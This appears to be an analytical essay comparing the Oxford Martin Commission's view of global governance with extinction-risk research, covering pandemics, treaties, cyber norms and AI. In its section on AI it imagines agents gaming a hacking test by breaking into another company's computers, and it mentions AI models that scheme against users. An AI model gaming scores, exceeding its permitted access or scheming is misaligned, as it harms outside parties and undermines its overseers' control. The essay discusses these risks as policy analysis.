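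Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This fixed threshold is easy to check, but it becomes a poorer guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing.

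The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the Bletchley summit. In it, scientists from many countries review the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks but leave policy recommendations to governments. Of the four instruments, the report most resembles the Commission's proposals for sharing information. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it depends on companies choosing to comply.

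The Oxford Martin School has also returned to the subject through its AI Governance Initiative, which combines technical research on AI with policy analysis. *Crucial Updates on the Evolving AGI Risk Landscape*, a podcast interview by The Trajectory, introduces Ord as a senior researcher at the initiative.

### Cremer and Kemp's objection

Cremer and Kemp want more research on extinction, but they think the field's dominant approach rests on values that few people share. They call this approach "techno-utopian" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists hope technology will turn people into something better than human. Total utilitarians think the best world is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people makes it better. Strong longtermists think effects on the far future should often decide what people do today. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers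 were consequentialists, only a fraction of whom are total utilitarians.

The values affect what counts as a disaster. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as nuclear extinction. Ord defines existential catastrophe more vaguely, as the loss of humanity's "long-term potential", and suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can protect a potential without first deciding what it includes.

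They also object to listing hazards and asking whether each could kill everyone. Researchers in disaster reduction treat risk as a combination of the hazard and people's exposure, vulnerability and response to it. Lists of things that could end humanity leave out moderate volcanic eruptions, which could do catastrophic damage if they hit critical infrastructure, but include speculative dangers because nobody can rule them out. Multiplying a tiny probability by the value of an enormous future makes this worse, since almost any far-fetched scenario can then seem to justify action.

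Cremer and Kemp's remaining complaint is about who makes decisions on dangerous technologies. Ord's book and *Future Proof* favour research on safe advanced AI, and Cremer and Kemp ask why they don't also favour delaying or stopping advanced AI, or consulting citizens about it. They think researchers give up on restraint too easily, and cite the 1976 treaty against weather modification in war, which seems to have curtailed research. They also warn that fear of extinction could become an excuse for emergency powers, as when the threat of nuclear war led to American presidents being able to order a launch alone.

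The charge about values is weaker against the argument from living people. Nobody has to be a transhumanist to want to save 8 million lives, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most moral views condemn extinction. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, offer a more technical defence of the larger argument. Some moral theories don't add up wellbeing. On one of them, what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, so a bigger future isn't automatically better. But suppose that N beings exist whatever humanity does, with average wellbeing a, and that humanity's survival adds n more with average wellbeing w. The new average is a + n(w − a)/(N + n). If N is much larger than n, this is close to a + (n/N)(w − a), which rises in proportion to the number added, much as a sum would. Tarsney and Thomas argue that N may be that large, counting animals and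 perhaps life elsewhere. Their reasoning supports the larger argument only if future lives are better than the average, and it won't persuade anyone who rejects this kind of arithmetic in ethics.

Part of the field already agreed with Cremer and Kemp about vulnerability. In its evidence to Parliament, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called a focus on individual hazards "dangerously simplistic". Its researchers break a catastrophe down into the vital system that fails, the way the damage spreads around the world and the failure to prevent or contain it. They recommend strengthening power and food supplies, which would help in many disasters, and they treat global injustice as a cause of extreme risk. They also cite work that Kemp co-wrote, so this was partly an argument within the field.

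The complaint about democracy is harder to answer. The researchers did give restraint some attention. The 2014 brief mentions limiting dangerous research, and Ord has raised the possibility of outlawing advanced AI agents while keeping other kinds of AI. But these are still experts' proposals about which risks everyone else should run, and AI governance has not done much to change that. Of the four instruments above, only the EU's rules went through an elected parliament.

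## Where the two views part, and what events since 2013 show

The Commissioners and the extinction researchers largely agree about why governments neglect the future. *Representation of Future Generations in United Kingdom Policy-Making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024), a chapter in an anthology on global risk, starts from the premise that short-term politics leads governments to neglect catastrophic risks. The Commission held much the same view. The two groups differ over how much curing short-termism would achieve, and events since 2013 offer some evidence on this question.

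### Short-term politics or the technologies themselves

The Commission sees politics as the main danger. It argues that people can foresee most serious hazards, so governments with longer horizons would deal with them. The extinction researchers doubt that longer horizons are enough, because some technologies could let one laboratory or a small group do irreversible harm even if every government were patient and well run.

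Covid-19 fits the Commission's account well. The Commission's report had listed new infections and weak public health systems six years before the outbreak. In March 2020, Robert Muggah and Ian Goldin called the pandemic "a crisis foretold". The world had recorded more than 12,000 outbreaks since 1980, and in 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) detected six of the eight diseases on its priority list. This was enough information to see that a pandemic was likely. Muggah and Goldin blamed the WHO's member states for giving it too little money and authority.

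Science did better than politics. William Hague (2025), a former British foreign secretary and now Chancellor of Oxford, said in a lecture at the Oxford Martin School that the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine took ten months to design and manufacture and saved 6.3 million lives in its first year. But he attributed this to ample resources and streamlined regulation, which depend heavily on governments, so the vaccine is also evidence that politics can work quickly.

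It is still unclear whether Covid-19 was a natural hazard or a technological accident. The Lancet Commission on the pandemic left open whether the virus jumped from animals to people or researchers created it and it escaped by accident. An escape would make it the kind of accident that the Oxford Martin Commission mentioned only in general terms and that FHI wanted laboratories to insure against. Governments prepared badly either way, but the origin matters a great deal for preventing the next pandemic.

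An engineered pandemic would be a harder test. Hague warned that people could misuse AI tools for biological design to make a pathogen deadlier or resistant to vaccines. Good hospitals and early detection would still save lives, but prevention would depend on controlling those tools and the supply of made-to-order DNA. Hague saw little or no progress on international safeguards for either.

He also quoted the British government's risk register, which puts the chance of another severe pandemic within five years as high as 25%. That is about 5.6% a year, and at that rate at least one severe pandemic in the next century is nearly certain. Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 over a century is for a much rarer and worse event, an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic. A government could become very good at handling severe pandemics and remain exposed to an existential one. Covid-19 is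 good evidence of how ready governments were, but little evidence of how bad a pandemic could get.

Mirror life may be the best argument for putting technology first. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and Hague said scientists had warned that work towards making them could end all life. A better health service would be little help. The only reliable protection is for nobody to make such organisms, but governments would need to maintain that restraint for decades, so the Commission's worry about short-termism still applies.

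If short-termism is the main problem, institutions for the long term ought to reduce catastrophic risk. But of the institutions that Jones and colleagues examined in six countries, only one had explicitly considered global catastrophic or existential risks. Hungary's commissioner for future generations took on more than 200 substantive legal cases a year, until a new government cut the office's budget and most of its powers after about four years. Israel's commission, which had powers over legislation, lasted from 2001 to 2006. Finland's parliamentary Committee for the Future has survived since 1993 with little formal power. Six cases can't prove much, but they suggest that an office strong enough to obstruct a government may not survive the next election.

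Researchers could learn more by comparing how countries with and without such institutions coped with Covid-19. Muggah and Goldin held up Singapore as an example to follow, and it has had a futures centre in its prime minister's office since 2009. But Singapore had also been through the SARS epidemic of 2003, so its preparation may owe more to experience than to foresight. Countries cannot prepare in this way for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Politics explains past failures better than technology does, partly because the worst failures that Bostrom and his colleagues worry about would leave nobody to study them.

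### Voluntary coalitions or binding rules

The Commission wanted willing countries, cities and companies to act together without waiting for everyone else. In his review for the Council on Foreign Relations, Stewart Patrick complained that the report passes over sovereignty and never explains how politicians' incentives would change. He asked what would persuade the Indian parliament to abolish farm subsidies that peasants live on. He also said that reforming the UN Security Council pits rising powers against established ones, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Great powers had usually built the world's institutions, as the United States did in the 1940s, and he found no account in the report of who would lead now.

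Pascal Lamy had discussed sovereignty nine days earlier in a Washington lecture, *Is Globalization in Need of Global Governance?* (Lamy, 2013). He said that treaties and international bodies depend on states, which can opt in or out. In his view, only horrors such as the world wars had produced enough political energy to overcome this, and progress stalled once people forgot them. He preferred to work around the problem by building coalitions that include other members besides states.

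*Addressing the Global Governance Deficit*, a HuffPost post setting out the Commission's case, adds that countries would begin by sharing information on voluntary platforms, such as the proposed exchanges on tax and cyber attacks. As they learned to work together, they would trust international bodies more and find it easier to agree on treaties. This is the best reply to Patrick because it starts where countries' interests already overlap. The approach would help less where those interests conflict, since a country that expects to lose can stay out.

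Lamy's strongest example in *Answering the crisis of multilateralism with polylateralism* (Lamy, 2021) is AIDS. He recalls that progress was slow while the issue stayed with governments and the WHO. It sped up after activists embarrassed politicians and drug companies, the companies settled a dispute over charging poor countries less, and philanthropists such as Bill Gates contributed money. He gives these outsiders much of the credit for the Global Fund, which finances the fight against the disease. He also praises the World Organisation for Animal Health. If a cow in an Argentine province catches foot-and-mouth disease, the province loses its market for meat, so the authorities have a strong reason to act. Governments that hoard software flaws face no such market penalty.

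The WHO's Pandemic Agreement tests the other approach. Member states adopted it on 20 May 2025, and the WHO describes it as legally binding. But Reuters' *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (2026) reports that it can't take effect until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Poorer countries want firm obligations in return for their samples and data. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New 'Method'* reports that at the World Health Assembly in May 2026, Nigeria said manufacturers should have to share technology and license local production, while the European Union warned against rules that would discourage research.

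The talks were still under way when Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reported on the ninth formal meeting in November. African countries had proposed that pathogen data stay with the countries or regions that supply them, and that manufacturers get access only after accepting their terms and signing a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. The WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the new target.

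Patrick would have predicted this. The negotiators know how pandemics spread but disagree about who gets the vaccines and who pays. The dispute is also a reason not to rely on goodwill. During Covid-19 rich countries bought up the early vaccines, and Indonesia told the November meeting that "no country wants its response to the next pandemics to depend on charity". Yet the attempt to negotiate a binding agreement has so far produced one that nobody can use. Hague also noted that the United States was leaving the WHO, so even a finished annex might not cover one of the most important countries.

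Lamy's point about catastrophes looks optimistic. Covid-19 was the worst pandemic in a century and created political energy, but the main treaty it inspired is still not in force almost seven years after the outbreak. And nobody can count on an existential catastrophe to prompt reform afterwards.

Governments have a permanent forum on cyber attacks, but no binding rules and not much of a coalition. The UN's Global Mechanism on information security held its first substantive session in July 2026. It inherited eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour from 2015, which WiredGov's *UN Norms* (2026) describes as the high point of UN cyber negotiations. Russia wants legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian association's account on namib.online. Other states think the existing norms are enough if governments apply them.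 Since the forum works by consensus, any state can block a change.

The rules for outsiders are just as restrictive. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, many of them operators and researchers with long experience of the subject. One state's objection was enough to block an applicant, and under the rules published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, the state didn't have to give a reason. CyberEx, the Commission's proposed exchange, depended on companies and governments sharing what they knew. The forum's smaller thematic groups may let in more experts when they first meet, from 7 to 11 December 2026, but these groups can't make decisions.

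The forum is also relevant to the Commission's idea that international bodies should have sunset clauses and close unless members renew them. EU Cyber Direct argues that the temporary groups that preceded the forum reached agreement because they were running out of time, though they also wasted a lot of it arguing about what would replace them. The permanent forum has a review every five years but no expiry date. If it produces less than its predecessors, that would support the Commission's case for sunset clauses.

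Older treaties show that binding rules can work between rivals, and how they fail. By Hague's figures, the two Cold War blocs had 69,000 nuclear warheads in 1986, and reduction treaties helped bring the number down to 17,000 by 2010. But a 1972 treaty that banned biological weapons provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and still developed smallpox as a weapon, though it also helped the WHO eradicate the disease.

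The World Trade Organization is a more recent warning. In 2013 Lamy said that no other international body had anything like its compulsory system for settling disputes. The United States later blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 there have been too few to hear a case. A coalition of members set up a voluntary arrangement to hear appeals among themselves, which Britain has agreed to join. This preserves part of the binding system, but only for members that take part.

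Lamy himself seems to have become less hopeful that coalitions can lead to treaties. He told the Aga Khan Foundation UK that his kind of coalition would not build "cathedrals, treaties, organisations", because only sovereign states can do that. He also conceded in 2021 that the method had little promise in the rivalry between the United States and China. This seriously limits its use for AI, since most of the leading developers are in those two countries.

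If the annex is in force by the next large outbreak, that outbreak would be a fair test of whether the pandemic rules lead countries to share samples sooner and get vaccines to poor countries earlier than in 2020 and 2021. For the dangers that worry the extinction researchers most, how many countries join a coalition matters less than which ones stay out. A climate coalition does some good even if half the world ignores it, but a coalition against engineered pathogens could fail because of one laboratory in a country that never joined. The case for binding rules with inspections is therefore much stronger for engineered pathogens.

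### Intelligent machines as a question of jobs

The Commission's summary hardly discusses intelligent machines. The jobs view comes mainly from Frey and Osborne's study at the Oxford Martin School, and Goldin later took it up. In 2020 he and Muggah warned that robots and software were taking away poor countries' advantage of cheap labour, in call centres as well as factories, just as Africa was expected to gain 100 million new workers within ten years. Bostrom's group was more concerned with whether people could keep control of machines cleverer than themselves.

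In 2013 there were good reasons to start with jobs. Computers were already replacing some workers, and governments had ministries, statistics and training schemes to help them respond. No superintelligence existed to examine, but Frey and Osborne could at least score existing occupations.

The worry about jobs has lasted, but Frey and Osborne thought low-paid workers were most at risk, whereas Hague expects AI to disrupt professional work first and robots to put pressure on manual jobs later. He thinks mass unemployment is possible within years if new jobs and retraining don't keep up. He also thinks most countries could lose tax revenue, because the firms that gain are concentrated in the United States and China.

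This is a forecast, and Hague gives no figures for jobs already lost to AI. It can't show whether the occupations that Frey and Osborne scored as high-risk are disappearing. New kinds of work could still appear fast enough to replace lost jobs, as they have after earlier waves of automation.

Security has changed more visibly. States at the UN's July session described AI as a force multiplier for attackers, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. They said it automates the search for software flaws, makes fraudulent messages more convincing and lets people with few resources attempt attacks that used to need experts. Countries as different as France, Japan and Brazil gave much the same account, though diplomats' descriptions are no substitute for measurements.

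These dangers come from people who misuse AI. Loss of control is a separate danger. For example, a developer might test the hacking skills of many AI agents and score the results. If the agents pursue a high score by any means available, some of them might break into another company's computers to find out how the scoring works, even though nobody told them to.

Such a break-in would fall far short of a catastrophe, and its possibility can't establish a risk close to Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI. But studying employment would not prepare a government for it. The UN's cyber norms might not help much either, because states wrote them for conduct directed by people, and EU Cyber Direct warns that the growing autonomy of AI strains them.

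It was reasonable in 2013 to put jobs first, but leaving out the control of AI is much harder to justify. The Commissioners were asking leaders to look decades ahead, and only about twelve years later Ord was discussing AI models that scheme against their users. Bostrom's programme, at the School that hosted the Commission, was already studying the problem, and the Commissioners could easily have added a paragraph on it. How serious the problem becomes will depend partly on whether scheming gets rarer as developers improve their safeguards or more frequent as models become more capable. On jobs, the key evidence will be whether people who lose professional work find other work at similar pay.

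### Where the views have met

The two views meet most clearly in *Our Common Agenda*, which the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published in September 2021 after member states asked him for ideas on the UN's future. He proposed an envoy for future generations, a "Futures Lab" to report on megatrends and catastrophic risks, and a new role for the Trusteeship Council, an idle UN body that once supervised territories on their way to independence. These proposals would have suited the Commission. But he also wrote explicitly about existential risk and called for regulation to align AI with shared values, a report on global risks every five years, and an emergency platform for large crises of any kind.

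Ord was among the outside experts who contributed, so the extinction researchers have a documented link to the text. There is no comparable evidence for the Commission. The word "megatrends" does not establish a link, because forecasters used it widely. Patrick also remarked in 2013 that the Commission's megatrends repeated much of an American intelligence report.

In September 2024 governments adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at a UN summit that Guterres had proposed. It is a political commitment that no court can enforce, so, like the Commission's coalitions, it depends on goodwill. Another of his proposals, a Global Digital Compact, led to a UN dialogue on AI governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The same diplomat chairs the cyber forum and co-chairs the AI dialogue.

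Hague's lecture combines the two views more fully than the Commission did. He never mentions its report, but he shares its complaint that states have stopped working together as their problems have become more connected. He also discusses engineered pathogens, mirror life and AI, and calls some of the dangers existential. His remedies include genetic screening at British airports to spot new pathogens, and new forms of global governance for threats that AI helps create. He also wants Britain at the forefront of AI, and light regulation for its quantum computing companies. He doesn't explain what should happen when the push to lead conflicts with caution, which is the question about competing interests that Patrick raised earlier.
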